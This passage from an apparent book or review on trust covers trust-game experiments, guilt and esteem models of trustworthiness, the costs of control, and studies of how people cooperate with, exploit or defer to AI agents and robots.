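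People could reasonably care less about a bot because it has no use for money. Participants knew that bots don't want money but thought bots behaved as if they did. Makovi and colleagues suggest that people share with bots mainly to show other people that they themselves are trustworthy. When all the players were human, 47 percent of helpers mentioned morality or another principle in explaining their decisions, compared with 21 percent when the beneficiary was a bot.

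In the third study, participants guessed how many others thought that helpers ought to share. Those who thought more people agreed rewarded sharing with more trust, by about 2.6 points for each additional 10 points of perceived agreement, after controlling for participants' own opinions and what they expected helpers to do. But the trust decisions were hypothetical, and the full statistical model explained less than 7 percent of the variation. Participants also consistently underestimated how many others agreed with the norm.

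Correcting this mistake had mixed results. In the fourth study, some of the earlier trustors returned about a year later and learned that 93 percent of people thought helpers should share. The extra trust that bots earned by sharing with humans then rose from 44 to 55 points, but the extra trust that humans earned by sharing with bots did not clearly change. In the fifth study, which compared separate groups, the extra trust rose from 37 to 46 points for humans who shared with bots but did not clearly change for bots that shared with humans.

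The fifth study excluded people who disbelieved the message, but it couldn't exclude those who would have disbelieved it from the group that never saw it. If people who think it normal to share with bots are also more likely to believe the message, some of the nine-point rise may come from the exclusions.

### When others may use AI

A machine can affect a group's norms without joining the group. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, studied groups in which humans made all the decisions but some might ask an AI for advice. Each of four players had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 coins to each player, and every token kept paid one coin to its owner. A selfish player should contribute nothing, but the group does best if everyone contributes everything.

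Participants in the two main treatments could not use AI. In one treatment, 81 people knew that nobody else in their group could use it either. In the other, 80 people learned that some of the others might be allowed to.

| | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed | 9.53 | 7.39 |
| What they thought others considered appropriate | 8.64 | 6.61 |
| What they considered appropriate themselves | 7.26 | 6.47 |
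| What they expected others to contribute | 7.79 | 7.28 |
| Share of conditional cooperators | 73% | 80% |

Contributions fell by 22 percent, though this was only just significant (*p* = 0.042 in a one-sided test). Among the beliefs, the clearest change was a weakening of the injunctive expectation, which is what participants thought *others* considered appropriate. Their own views and their empirical expectation, which is what they thought others would contribute, did not change significantly.

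Lower expectations can't explain most of the fall in contributions. Even someone who matched the expected drop token for token would have contributed only half a token less, but the average contribution fell by more than two. Participants also felt less close to group members who might use AI.

Conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do, were about as common when AI was a possibility as in the other treatment. But when AI was a possibility, they raised their own contribution by 0.14 tokens less for each extra token the others contributed.

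Atella-Suri and Kube expected AI to help in a second game, in which everyone's reward depended on whoever made the least effort. A good adviser would point out that the whole group earns most when everyone works hard. But effort fell in this game too, from 12.6 to 10.4 hours out of a possible 20. Here participants did expect significantly less effort from the others, so cutting their own made sense.

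Participants had some reason to be suspicious of AI advice. The researchers asked two chatbots what to do in the first game, 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 runs. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 runs and everything in 54. Participants didn't know which system, if any, the others might consult.

It is harder to tell whether AI itself caused the fall. Participants in the second treatment had to follow a rule that didn't bind everyone else, and they might have resented that just as much if the others could have consulted a lawyer. Participants also reported their beliefs after contributing, so some may have adjusted them to justify what they had done.

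### Norms that change when machines join

Later experiments have varied the design of Makovi and colleagues' studies. Mutzner and colleagues had 236 people play ten rounds of a similar contribution game in groups of three humans and one bot. They told some participants that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The label changed average contributions by less than half a token out of 100, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than five tokens. Participants in the two conditions reported similar norms and responded equally strongly to their group's contributions in the previous round.

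Mutzner and colleagues point out that players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the AI had done. The experiment may also have been a weak test of how people respond to a machine. Whether the bot contributed everything or nothing made no significant difference, so participants may have paid little attention to the fourth player.

People seem to react more when the rest of the group is made up of machines. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) ran a repeated contribution game with nearly 2,000 participants and found a "machine penalty", meaning that people cooperated less with partners they took to be machines. Peer rewards and peer punishments each increased cooperation, but only the two together removed the penalty. The combination was inefficient when people thought their partners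 were human, so a rule that works well in one kind of group may work badly in the other.

These results cause problems for a model that estimates a norm from human groups and holds it fixed when machines join. Suppose each member of a group contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 tokens for every token the others contribute on average. Contributions then settle at 10 tokens each. If everyone's response weakens by 0.14, as in Atella-Suri and Kube's experiment, contributions settle at 7.4. They also estimated that the general level of contributions was 0.75 tokens higher, which would raise the figure to 8.8. Every member is still a conditional cooperator, so a modeller who only counted types would miss the fall.

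A better model would let the norm depend on how many machines are in the group, whether people can see what each member does, and what they think others approve of. Holding the norm fixed may be a reasonable simplification for a group like Mutzner and colleagues', where one machine is among several people and members see only a total. It is riskier when Ruth deals directly with a seller's agent, because she can see who kept the money and may doubt that anyone would blame her for cheating the agent in return.

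Machines can also influence norms by judging people. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) extracts the rules that language models use to decide who deserves a good reputation and tests in simulations whether those rules can sustain cooperation. If shopping agents start rating sellers, their rules will affect which sellers people think they ought to trust. A modeller can't work out those rules from the payoffs alone. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that what a language model treats as at stake depends on its training and instructions, so two groups of agents could develop different norms while playing the same game.

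## How being trusted changes what people do

When Ruth hands her neighbour her card, she might tell him, "I know I can trust you," presumably hoping this will make him less likely to keep the change. If she is right, her odds of getting the change back depend partly on whether she trusts him, unlike the odds of drawing a white marble from a bowl.

Suppose the neighbour has a 25 percent chance of being honest if he thinks she doubts him, and a 60 percent chance if he thinks she is confident in him. With the payoffs from the yes-or-no game, trusting him is worth $9.75 to her at the lower odds and $12.20 at the higher ones, while refusing is worth $10. If she treats the lower odds as fixed, she will turn down a good bet. The betting formula still works, but she has to use the odds that her own trust will produce.

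Economists and philosophers use the term "trust responsiveness" for the tendency to behave in a more trustworthy way because one believes that someone trusts one. This behavior depends on a second-order belief, which is a belief about what another person believes.

### Does trust fulfil itself?

Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo (2007), in *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust*, tested for trust responsiveness with 80 people in Oxford, mostly students. Half were trustors and half were trustees, and each person played four rounds with different partners. A round went like this:

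1. The trustor stated how likely she thought her partner was to honour trust.
2. The trustee saw the average of the figures that the *other* trustors in the session had stated.
3. He guessed what his own partner had stated.
4. She chose whether to trust, and at the same time he chose whether to honour trust if she did.

The researchers never showed a trustee his own partner's figure, because a trustor who expected him to see it might have exaggerated to win him over. They paid for accurate statements and guesses. They also had the trustee choose before he knew whether she had trusted him. Otherwise, nearly every trustee would have concluded that his partner was confident, leaving little variation to study.

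If the trustor trusted the trustee and he honoured her trust, each gained £3. If he betrayed her, he gained £4.50 and she lost £3. The three versions of the game differed only in what happened if she refused to trust him.

| Version | If she refused: trustor, trustee | Trustors who trusted | Trustees who honoured trust | Estimated honour rate as the trustee's guess rises from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
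| Gratuitous | £0, £3 | 33% | 27% | 21% throughout |
| Kind | £0, £0 | 52% | 40% | 21% to 70% |
| Needy | −£1.50, £0 | 61% | 52% | 21% to 92% |

In the kind and needy versions, trustees were much more likely to honour trust if they thought their partner expected them to. In the gratuitous version, what they thought their partner expected seemed to make no difference. The trustee in that version already had his £3, so he gained from his partner's trust only if he cheated. Bacharach and colleagues compare such cases to a neighbour who goes away on an impulse and leaves a note asking someone to feed the cat. An escaped prisoner of war who asks a cottager to hide him isn't doing the cottager a favour either, but his need may move the cottager in a way the cat owner's note would not.

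So trust seems to influence people only if they think well of the person who offers it, or at least don't feel taken for granted. But the result for the gratuitous version is rather fragile. In the researchers' first statistical model, which included many other variables, trustees' guesses had a significant effect in that version too, and the effect disappeared only as the researchers removed the variables that weren't significant.

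The findings are hard to reconcile with some theories in which people repay kindness. A trustor who hands over money because she is sure she will profit isn't being especially generous. On one such theory, a trustee should therefore feel less obliged to a confident trustor than to a doubtful one. In two of the three versions, the Oxford trustees acted as if they felt more obliged to the confident trustor.

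It is harder to show that the trustees' beliefs caused their behaviour. People often assume that others think as they do, so an honest trustee may expect his partner to expect honesty. His guess would then result from his honesty rather than cause it. Bacharach and colleagues reply that such projection should produce the same relationship between guesses and behaviour in all three versions, but the relationship differed between them.

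In 2010, the economists Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues tested the causal claim more directly. They asked trustors what they expected, then passed the answers on to the trustees without having told the trustors they would. The correlation between what trustors expected and what trustees did was close to zero. Projection may therefore explain more of the Oxford result than Bacharach and colleagues thought.

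### The cost of imposing a minimum

If trust improves people's behavior, visible distrust may worsen it. In *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), each trustee received 120 points and decided how many to pass to a trustor, who received double the amount passed. Before he decided, the trustor could force him to pass at least a small minimum. This cost her nothing and protected her from a trustee who would otherwise have given nothing.

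In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Falk and Kosfeld report that most trustees gave less if the trustor imposed a minimum. Most trustors left their partners free to choose, and on average they received more than those who imposed one.

Whether a minimum raises the trustor's earnings depends on how high it is. Suppose four trustees in ten would give nothing and the other six would each give 40 points, but any minimum annoys those six into giving only 30. The average gift is 24 points without a minimum, 20 with a minimum of 5, 22 with a minimum of 10, and 26 with a minimum of 20. A low minimum does the most harm because it offends the generous trustees and gets little from the selfish ones. Falk and Kosfeld also found that trustors' earnings did not steadily rise or fall as the minimum increased.

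Trustees probably react less badly to control than the original experiment suggested. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times. They largely confirmed the negative reaction, but it was usually too weak to outweigh what the trustor gained by imposing a minimum. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

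Checking up on a trustee takes the trustor time and effort, and it has a separate disadvantage if the trustee minds being checked. This second disadvantage matters when Ruth chooses between her neighbour and her software agent. If she sets a $100 limit on the card before she gives it to her neighbour, he may feel insulted and take less care over the flour. Setting the same limit for the agent doesn't have this disadvantage.

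### Esteem, hope and trust that comes first

In *The Cunning of Trust* (1995), the philosopher Philip Pettit attributed trust responsiveness to people's wish for esteem. When Ruth openly relies on her neighbour, she shows him and anyone watching that she thinks he is reliable. He enjoys her good opinion and will lose it if he cheats her. She can therefore have reason to trust him even if she knows nothing about his character, as long as he cares what people think of him. Pettit called this cunning because the wish for esteem, which isn't especially admirable, leads people to act as if they were virtuous.

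Wanting a trustor's esteem is different from feeling sympathy for her. Bacharach and colleagues distinguish a trustor's disappointment with what she gets from her disappointment with the person she trusted. They cite the philosopher Daniel Hausman's example of Oliver Twist, who is distraught that Mr Brownlow, a man he respects, will think he has stolen the books entrusted to him, even though Mr Brownlow can afford to lose them.

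Pettit's account, which relies on the wish for esteem, may explain less in the laboratory than among people who will see each other again. The Oxford players sat behind screens and learned nothing about each other's choices between rounds, so a trustee had little reputation to protect. Some may still have cared about the opinion of a stranger who would never know who they were.

It also has a problem when the trustee understands why he is being trusted. If the neighbour realises that Ruth doubts his honesty and is relying on his vanity, her trust no longer shows that she thinks well of him, so he has no good opinion to lose. The philosopher Victoria McGeer proposed a different explanation in *Trust, Hope and Empowerment* (2008). On her view, a person who trusts beyond the evidence is hopeful about what the trustee can be. He comes to see himself as she sees him, which helps him live up to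 her hope. Pettit and McGeer later combined their ideas in a joint paper, arguing that someone who makes her reliance clear gives the trustee a reason to be reliable and makes him better able to act on that reason.

Some people trust others in order to have this effect. In 1960 the philosopher H. J. N. Horsburgh called this therapeutic trust. Parents may leave a teenager in charge of the house for a weekend, even though they think a party is quite likely, because they want him to become someone they can rely on. Holton's shopkeeper, who puts a convicted thief on the till, may be doing the same.

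The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi doubts that this is trust in the full sense. If the parents hand over the keys because it will be good for their son, and not because they believe he will behave, he would be right to feel that they don't quite trust him. Knowing that they expect a party could also spoil the effect, since it gives him less to live up to.

The betting model can explain why the parents take the chance. Suppose they think the odds of good behaviour are 20 percent, which makes trusting him worth $9.40 in the yes-or-no game, or 60 cents less than refusing. If being trusted now will raise the odds to 50 percent next time, trusting him then will be worth $1.50 more than refusing, which more than makes up for the loss on the first weekend. But the model assumes the rise from 20 to 50 percent, which is what Pettit and McGeer were trying to explain.

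### Guilt about letting someone down

Game theorists can explain part of it with what they call a psychological game, in which a player's payoff depends on beliefs as well as on what everyone does. Let *t* be the trustee's estimate of how likely the trustor thought he was to honour her trust. With the payoffs from the yes-or-no game, he believes that she expected

15*t* + 8(1 − *t*) = 8 + 7*t* dollars.

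If he betrays her she gets $8, so she ends up 7*t* dollars short of what he thinks she expected. Let *g* be his guilt weight, which means that each dollar of her disappointment bothers him as much as losing *g* dollars of his own. Betrayal is then worth 22 − 7*gt* to him and honouring her trust is worth 15. He honours it when

22 − 7*gt* ≤ 15, which gives *g* × *t* ≥ 1.

A trustee with a guilt weight of 2 will therefore be honest if he thinks the trustor saw at least a 50% chance that he would be. A trustee with a weight of 0.9 will cheat however much she trusted him, because *t* can't be more than 1. In the simpler model, where guilt was a fixed sum, the trustor's expectations made no difference.

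The trustor can raise *t* by trusting. If she cares only about money, she will trust only if she thinks there is at least a 2/7 chance that the trustee will honour her trust. A trustee who knows this will conclude that *t* is at least 2/7, and will honour her trust if his guilt weight is 3.5 or more. If he knows that she is as wary as the average trustor at Harvard, who wanted a 54 percent chance, a weight of about 1.85 is enough. Betrayal aversion makes people trust less often, but it could make trustees more likely to honour the trust they receive.

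The model also shows how trust can be self-fulfilling across a whole group. Suppose that 30 percent of trustees have a guilt weight of 4, 40 percent have a weight of 1.5, and 30 percent feel no guilt. If everyone knows that trustors expect 30 percent of trustees to be honest, only those with a weight above about 3.3 will be honest, and they make up 30 percent of the group. If everyone knows that trustors expect 70 percent to be honest, a weight above about 1.43 is enough, so 70 percent will be honest. Either expectation would therefore be correct for the same group of people.

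Falk and Kosfeld's result also fits. A trustor who imposes a minimum reveals that she doesn't expect much, which lowers *t*, and a trustee who thinks she expected little feels less guilty about giving little. But many trustees who reacted badly also complained that the minimum restricted their freedom, which a model of guilt doesn't account for.

The model also doesn't explain why trust worked differently in the three Oxford games. Once the trustor had trusted, the payoffs in all three were identical, so the model predicts that a trustee needed the same guilt weight, *g*, to honor that trust at a given *t*. Economists could let *g* rise when the trustee is grateful or the trustor is in need, which is close to what Bacharach and colleagues suggest. Economists would then have to say in advance what makes people grateful.

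Other motives predict different behaviour from guilt in some cases:

- If Ruth's card company will refund whatever her neighbour steals, she won't end up any worse off than she expected. A man who feels guilty only about her losses will steal, while one who wants to keep her respect may not.
- If the neighbour knows that she has low expectations of him, guilt gives him little reason to be honest. Pride might give him more, because he would enjoy proving her wrong.
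- If nobody will ever find out, esteem gives him no reason to be honest, but he might still want to *deserve* her trust.

Economists can model most of this. Esteem is a belief about a person, so a psychological game can include it. The wish to deserve trust could be modelled as a fixed penalty for cheating that doesn't depend on what anyone expects. Something like this wish may explain why, according to the statistical model, 21 percent of Oxford trustees would have honoured trust even if they thought their partner had no confidence in them.

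McGeer's idea is harder to include, because on her account being trusted changes the trustee. In the guilt model, trust raises *t* but doesn't change *g*. If the teenager comes back from his weekend in charge caring more about letting people down, *g* has risen. A modeller could add a rule that *g* grows each time someone trusts him, but the rule would describe the change without explaining it.

### When a machine does the trusting

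Roboticists usually study people's trust in robots. Wacquez and colleagues quote a paper's claim that a robot need not trust anyone back, and currently can't. But a program can still do what a trustor does. Ruth's agent might pay a seller before he ships the flour, and a self-driving car might pull out and rely on another driver to brake.

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) studied how people respond to being trusted. In their trust game, both players got 30 points if the first player chose not to trust the second. If she trusted him, the second player could choose 70 points each, or 100 for himself and none for her. Some participants played with another person and others with an AI programmed to trust as often as people did.

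Seventy-five percent of trustees honoured the trust of a human partner, but only 34 percent honoured the trust of an AI partner. Trustees had been about equally likely to predict that a human and an AI would trust them, at 79 and 83 percent. Trustors also treated the two alike, trusting a human 74 percent of the time and the AI 78 percent. So people were willing to deal with the AI, but they were much more likely to take advantage of it than of a person.

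Karpus and colleagues tested whether people cooperated less with an AI because they wanted to beat it. They used a Stag Hunt, where defecting against a cooperative partner puts a player ahead of the partner but earns the player less than cooperating would. Cooperation was nearly as common with the AI (80 percent) as with a human (86 percent). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting against a cooperative partner earns the player more, 36 percent cooperated with the AI and 49 percent with a human.

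A trustor who expects to profit isn't being kind, so the researchers also designed a game in which the partner's move was a pure favour. The participant first took a chance on the partner. The partner could then take a safe payoff, or pass it up and let the participant either split four stars evenly or keep all four. Forty-three percent of participants returned the favour when the partner was a human and 22 percent when it was an AI. People who exploited the AI also felt less guilty than those who exploited a human.

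This is what the guilt model predicts if people think a machine can't be disappointed. But the experiment doesn't show which part of the formula changed, because the researchers asked trustees whether the AI would trust them, not what they thought it expected in return. A trustee may have thought that the AI expected nothing, which would make *t* zero, or that it expected honesty but wouldn't mind being cheated, which would make *g* zero. Designers could change the first belief by having the machine state what it expects, but not the second.

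The philosopher Ophelia Deroy, who worked on the study, favours the second explanation. MindBlog (2021) quotes her as saying that with a bot there is "no feeling that you have broken any mutual obligation". In *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a press release from her university, LMU, she adds that people will use a robot selfishly once they realise that it will cooperate whatever they do. She warns that if no driver lets self-driving cars into traffic, the cars will themselves cause traffic jams.

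### How far the result holds

Upadhyaya and Galizzi (2023), in *In bot we trust?*, repeated the trust game online with 539 people as trustees and found a smaller gap. People who scored a point higher on a five-point scale of honesty and humility were about 11 percentage points more likely to honour trust, and the effect was the same for humans and bots. None of the personality traits they measured narrowed the gap, nor did a favourable attitude to AI.

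Karpus, Shirai and colleagues then ran the original trust game and Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025). The table shows how often trustees honoured trust in the three studies.

| Where | Trusted by a human | Trusted by a machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2021) | 75% | 34% | 41 points |
| United Kingdom (2023) | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
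| Japan (2025) | 66% | 56% | 10 points |

The gap in Japan was not statistically significant, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma there was almost no gap. Karpus and colleagues conclude that people in Japan don't exploit machines in this way. But they calculate that their study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one they observed. The evidence is better for a smaller gap in Japan than for no gap.

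Japanese participants who had exploited the AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, and felt much the same about exploiting a human. Americans reported 0.7 after exploiting the AI and 1.5 after exploiting a human. These averages leave out everyone who honoured trust, presumably including the people who would have felt guiltiest about cheating, so they may understate how much guilt affects behaviour. The researchers also point out that they found only a correlation, so they can't say that guilt protects machines from exploitation in Japan.

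According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people cooperate less with machines than with other people, most clearly in games that they play once and without communicating. If they meet the same machine again, they have a selfish reason to keep it cooperative. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reviews the wider research and finds that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. It also observes that people can feel they owe a machine less in return even when it cooperates.

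### A robot that defers to people

A machine can also show trust in someone's judgement. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, had people estimate lengths on a tablet alongside a partner. Some thought the partner was iCub, a humanoid robot they had met beforehand, and others thought it was a computer. The same algorithm produced both partners' answers, which were more accurate than any participant's.

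In some rounds the participant saw her partner's estimate and could move her answer towards it, and in others the partner could move towards hers. The researchers made the partner defer to her a great deal in one condition and very little in another. People working with other people tend to give more weight to the opinions of someone who has taken theirs seriously.

When the robot deferred to participants, their own estimates became less accurate, whereas the estimates of those who worked with the computer improved. Zonca and colleagues think that participants took the robot's deference as a sign of incompetence and stopped learning from it. Yet participants still moved their final answers towards the robot's as much as before. The researchers suggest that they didn't want to show the robot that they had lost confidence in it.

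If so, people were being polite to a robot, much as Dunning and colleagues' participants were polite to strangers. Participants followed the robot less in a final set of rounds, after which they wouldn't deal with it again. Zonca and Sciutti (2021), in *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?*, take this to mean that people hid their distrust when they expected to meet the robot again. But the drop was not significantly larger with the robot than with the computer, so the experiment doesn't establish that.

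The study concerns trust in people's skill rather than their honesty, and nobody could gain by betraying the robot. But it points to a difficulty for Pettit's account, because being trusted is flattering only if the trustor has some judgement. Trust is not flattering when it comes from a robot that defers to a person who is usually wrong, or from a program that trusts everyone.

Zonca and Sciutti suggest that a robot might sometimes withdraw its trust from people who don't trust it, as a friend might, to show them that they have broken a norm. This would at least give its trust some value. They admit that withdrawing trust could upset people, and that a robot caring for a patient should put the patient's safety first.

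### Letting down the person behind the machine

People might still feel obliged to repay a machine's trust if they think a human benefits. Upadhyaya and Galizzi describe a 2023 study by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues that varied who received a machine's winnings. People reciprocated when the money went to the programmer or to another person, but not when no human benefited or when they didn't know where the money went. Upadhyaya and Galizzi hadn't told their own participants who would receive the bots' winnings, which may partly explain why the bots did badly.

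People may exploit an AI even when they know it is earning money for the institution it represents. Participants did so in one of the replications that Karpus and colleagues ran in 2021, perhaps because the institution was too remote to make them feel guilty.

Suppose a flour seller has a guilt weight of 2 and believes his customers put the chance of honest treatment at 80 percent. If Ruth comes to his shop, *g* × *t* is 1.6 and he sells her good flour. If she sends her agent, and dealing with a program halves the guilt he feels about her, *g* × *t* falls to 0.8 and he cheats her. Her expectations haven't changed, so she will be as disappointed as if he had cheated her in person.

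The agent could tell the seller that it is shopping for a woman who is counting on him. That might work if he believes it and the message makes him think of her. But programs can send such messages as easily as they can show kindness, and sellers who receive a hundred of them a day will probably stop thinking about the people they describe.

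## What trust games and questionnaires measure

Researchers measure a person's trust in an agent by how much money she gives it, what she says when asked, and how she feels when it lets her down. These measures don't always agree. In a study by Schniter and colleagues, trustors sent humans and robots almost the same amounts, but a robot's actions affected their anger and gratitude less than a human's did.

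Survey answers can also differ from behaviour. The best-known survey question asks whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful in dealing with people. Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales, in *Understanding Trust*, describe two studies in which the answers predicted how much people returned in a trust game but not how much they sent, so the question may measure trustworthiness. But studies of German and Dutch households found that answers to other survey questions about trust correlated with the amount sent.

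### Why trustees return money

Suppose the flour seller sends Ruth's agent good flour after all. He may feel that he owes it to her, but he may also be generous to everyone, or worried that somebody is watching. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz (2025), in *What Does the Trust Game Measure?*, argues that the standard trust game leaves the trustee's motive open in the same way, so researchers aren't entitled to treat a return of money as a sign of trustworthiness. With its philosophical premise written out, the argument is:

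1. A trustee may return money because the trustor counted on him, but he may also do so for other reasons, such as generosity or a dislike of unequal outcomes.
2. The amount he returns doesn't reveal which reason moved him.
3. He shows that he is trustworthy only if he returns the money for the right sort of reason.
4. So returning money doesn't show that he is trustworthy.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment in which the economist James Cox compared the trust game with two control games. In one, the first player could send money but the second couldn't return any. In the other, the second player received as much money as he would have in the trust game, but nobody had sent it.

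| Decision | Average amount |
|---|---|
| First player sends money that the second can return | $5.97 |
| First player sends money that the second can't return | $3.63 |
| Second player gives money after the first has trusted him | $4.94 |
| Second player gives money without anyone having trusted him | $2.06 |

Second players gave away $2.06 even when they had no trust to repay, so about 42 percent of what trustees return may be plain generosity. They returned $2.88 more when they had been trusted, which suggests that being trusted also matters. Ashraf et al. found that unconditional kindness explained most of the differences between trustees in three countries, and that reciprocity explained comparatively little. These results can both hold if being trusted raises everyone's returns by a similar amount and people differ mainly in how generous they are.

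Many economists would reject the third premise. They call a trustee trustworthy if people who trust him benefit, whatever his reasons. D'Cruz thinks social scientists changed what they meant by trust, without noticing, when they adopted the game. Dropping the requirement of a good motive still doesn't fully justify the usual interpretation. On Hawley's account, a trustworthy person keeps his commitments, whatever his motive, but an anonymous trustee hasn't made any unless accepting the money counts as one.

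Motives also affect how well a return predicts what the trustee will do elsewhere. Suppose two trustees and their partners each start with $10. Each partner sends $5, which is tripled to $15, so the trustee has $25 and the partner has $5. Both trustees return $10, one because he dislikes being ahead and the other to repay his partner's trust. An experimenter who saw only this game would give them the same score for trustworthiness. If the partners had started with $30 instead, they would have had $25 left after sending $5, the same as the trustees. The first trustee would then have returned nothing, while the second might still have returned $10.

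D'Cruz's conclusion therefore seems right about any single trustee in the standard game. Control games like Cox's can show how much a group's returns depend on being trusted, but not why a particular person returned money.

### Why trustors send money

A trustor's motives are just as unclear. She may send $5 because she expects to get it back, because she doesn't mind a gamble, or because she is happy to give up $5 so that a stranger can have $15. In Cox's experiment, the players who moved first sent an average of $3.63 when they couldn't get anything back, 61 percent of the average sent in the trust game.

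Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi recommend having the same people play both games, where possible, and subtracting the gift from the transfer. In one experiment with both games, people sent $4.33 when the partner could return money and about $1.35 when he couldn't. The difference was larger for people who expected more back.

Subtraction has its own problems. Ashraf and colleagues found that the order in which people played the games affected the results. The method also assumes that trustors are equally generous in both games. A woman who would give a stranger $4 might send him $5 in the trust game only because she expects him to repay it. Subtraction would attribute just $1 of that to trust, although trust was her reason for sending all $5.

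Attitudes to risk are hard to separate from trust. One study that Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi review found no systematic relationship between people's attitudes to lotteries and how much they sent, although people who dislike lotteries should send less if trusting someone is a bet. In another, trustors learned that they would meet one of four trustees, who had each already decided whether to return half the money. They chose how much to send for each possible number of trustees who had decided to return it, from none to four. The attitudes to risk they showed in these choices predicted how much they sent in an ordinary trust game, but a standard lottery test didn't. People may feel differently about risks that come from other people, as Bohnet and Zeckhauser's work on betrayal suggests.

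Sapienza and colleagues tried to isolate the trustor's beliefs by asking about them. In their data, 502 business students in Chicago each played both roles, with different partners. Trustors started with $50 and trustees with nothing. After deciding what to send, the students predicted how much a trustee would return for every possible transfer, and could earn $10 for each prediction that came close.

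Students who expected more back sent more, but only among those who sent over a quarter of their money. A quarter might matter because sending that much leaves both players with the same amount. If a trustor sends $12.50, she keeps $37.50 and the trustee receives $37.50. She can therefore send up to $12.50 just to share her luck, even if she expects nothing in return.

The researchers conclude that the best measure of trust in the game is how much people expect back from a large transfer. Answers to the survey question about trusting most people correlated with these expectations, but not with expectations about small transfers. Students tended to assume that others would return about as much as they would themselves. This may explain why the survey question sometimes predicts trustworthiness, since honest people are more likely to think others are honest.

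Their conclusion depends on Gambetta's definition, in which trust is a belief about what someone will do. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, as Mayer and colleagues define it, a student who expects a good return but keeps her money doesn't trust very much. The amount a student sends is then part of what researchers want to know, even though generosity distorts it.

The same students also show how much the answer depends on the question.

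| Question or decision | Result |
|---|---|
| Said that most people can be trusted | 54% of students |
| Were confident that their university would run a housing lottery fairly | 87% of students |
| Chance that a stranger would return a lost wallet containing $1,000 | 35% on average |
| Share of their $50 that they sent to a trustee | 38% on average |

These figures aren't all on the same scale, but it would be hard to choose one as the students' level of trust. The students trusted the university with a lottery far more than they trusted a stranger with a wallet, as we would expect from Hardin's formula, "A trusts B to do X".

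### The case for the game

A trustor who sends $5 can lose it, but she risks no money by saying that most people can be trusted. Other researchers can also repeat the game with the same payoffs, as they have well over a hundred times, and compare results across countries whose languages have different words for trust.

Some evidence suggests that generosity isn't the main motive for sending money. If it were, trustors should send more to poor trustees than to rich ones. *Does the Trust Game Measure Trust?* (2012) found that they don't, and concluded that trust is the dominant motive. However, trustors might expect a poor trustee to keep more of the money, so they could feel more generous towards him but trust him less, and the two effects could cancel out.

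A trust game loses the advantage of real stakes when the money is imaginary. Oksanen, Savela and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, defend the game as a measure of actual behaviour, but they asked 1,077 Americans what they would do with an imaginary $1,000. Calling the other player a robot or an AI made no difference to the amount people said they would send. Participants said they would send more to players called "jdrx894" than to those called "Michael", which is difficult to explain as a judgement about who would return the money.

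A game can still be useful even if it measures several motives at once. Suppose trustors in two towns are equally generous and willing to take risks. If those in one town send more, they probably expect more back. But this reasoning may fail when researchers compare a human trustee with a machine, because people may be less generous to a program that has no use for money.

### When a machine decides for someone else

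In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) partly avoided this problem by ensuring that a person always benefited. Their online experiment had 3,552 participants, of whom 2,905 played five games in pairs. In some cases ChatGPT took over one player's decisions, but that player still received the money. In the trust game, a trustor with five units could send two, which became six, and the trustee could return any part of the six.

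74 percent of trustors sent the money when a person was deciding for the other side, compared with 62 percent when ChatGPT was. Trustees returned an average of 2.55 units if a person had decided to trust them, and 2.35 if ChatGPT had. An earlier version of the paper, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, reports 73 percent instead of 74 and estimates that these changes reduced players' earnings in each role by about 3.5 percent.

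In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, trustees returned only 8 percent less when ChatGPT had made the trustor's decision than when a person had. The American trustees in Karpus and colleagues' experiment were less than half as likely to honour an AI's trust as a human's. One likely reason for the difference is that Dvorak and colleagues' trustees knew a real person would get whatever they returned.

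In another part of the experiment, participants didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. They behaved much as they did with people, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT. When players could secretly let ChatGPT decide for them, they did so for 41 percent of their decisions. An index combining choices from all five games was 0.69 when participants knew they faced a human, 0.65 when they knew they faced ChatGPT, and 0.71 when they didn't know which they faced. If they had treated an unknown partner as having a 41 percent chance of being ChatGPT, the index should have been about 0.67.

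This is hard to explain if people simply estimate the odds and bet on them. Participants may have given an unknown partner the benefit of the doubt to avoid treating a person badly by mistake. They also made only one decision in each situation, whereas participants who knew who was deciding made two, one for a human partner and one for ChatGPT. Making both decisions side by side may have encouraged those participants to treat the two partners differently. Schniter and colleagues gave each trustor only one kind of partner and found no difference in the amounts sent.

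Dvorak and colleagues report that people had less faith in ChatGPT's kindness than in other people's. But they infer this belief from decisions to trust and cooperate, which also depend on generosity, so their index can't show which of the two changed. Their questionnaire separates them better. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated AI at 2.08 for being trustworthy and cooperative, compared with 2.25 for humans. They also said they cared less about equality when AI was deciding (2.99) than when a human was (3.26). These answers suggest that people both expected less kindness from AI and were less generous when it was deciding.

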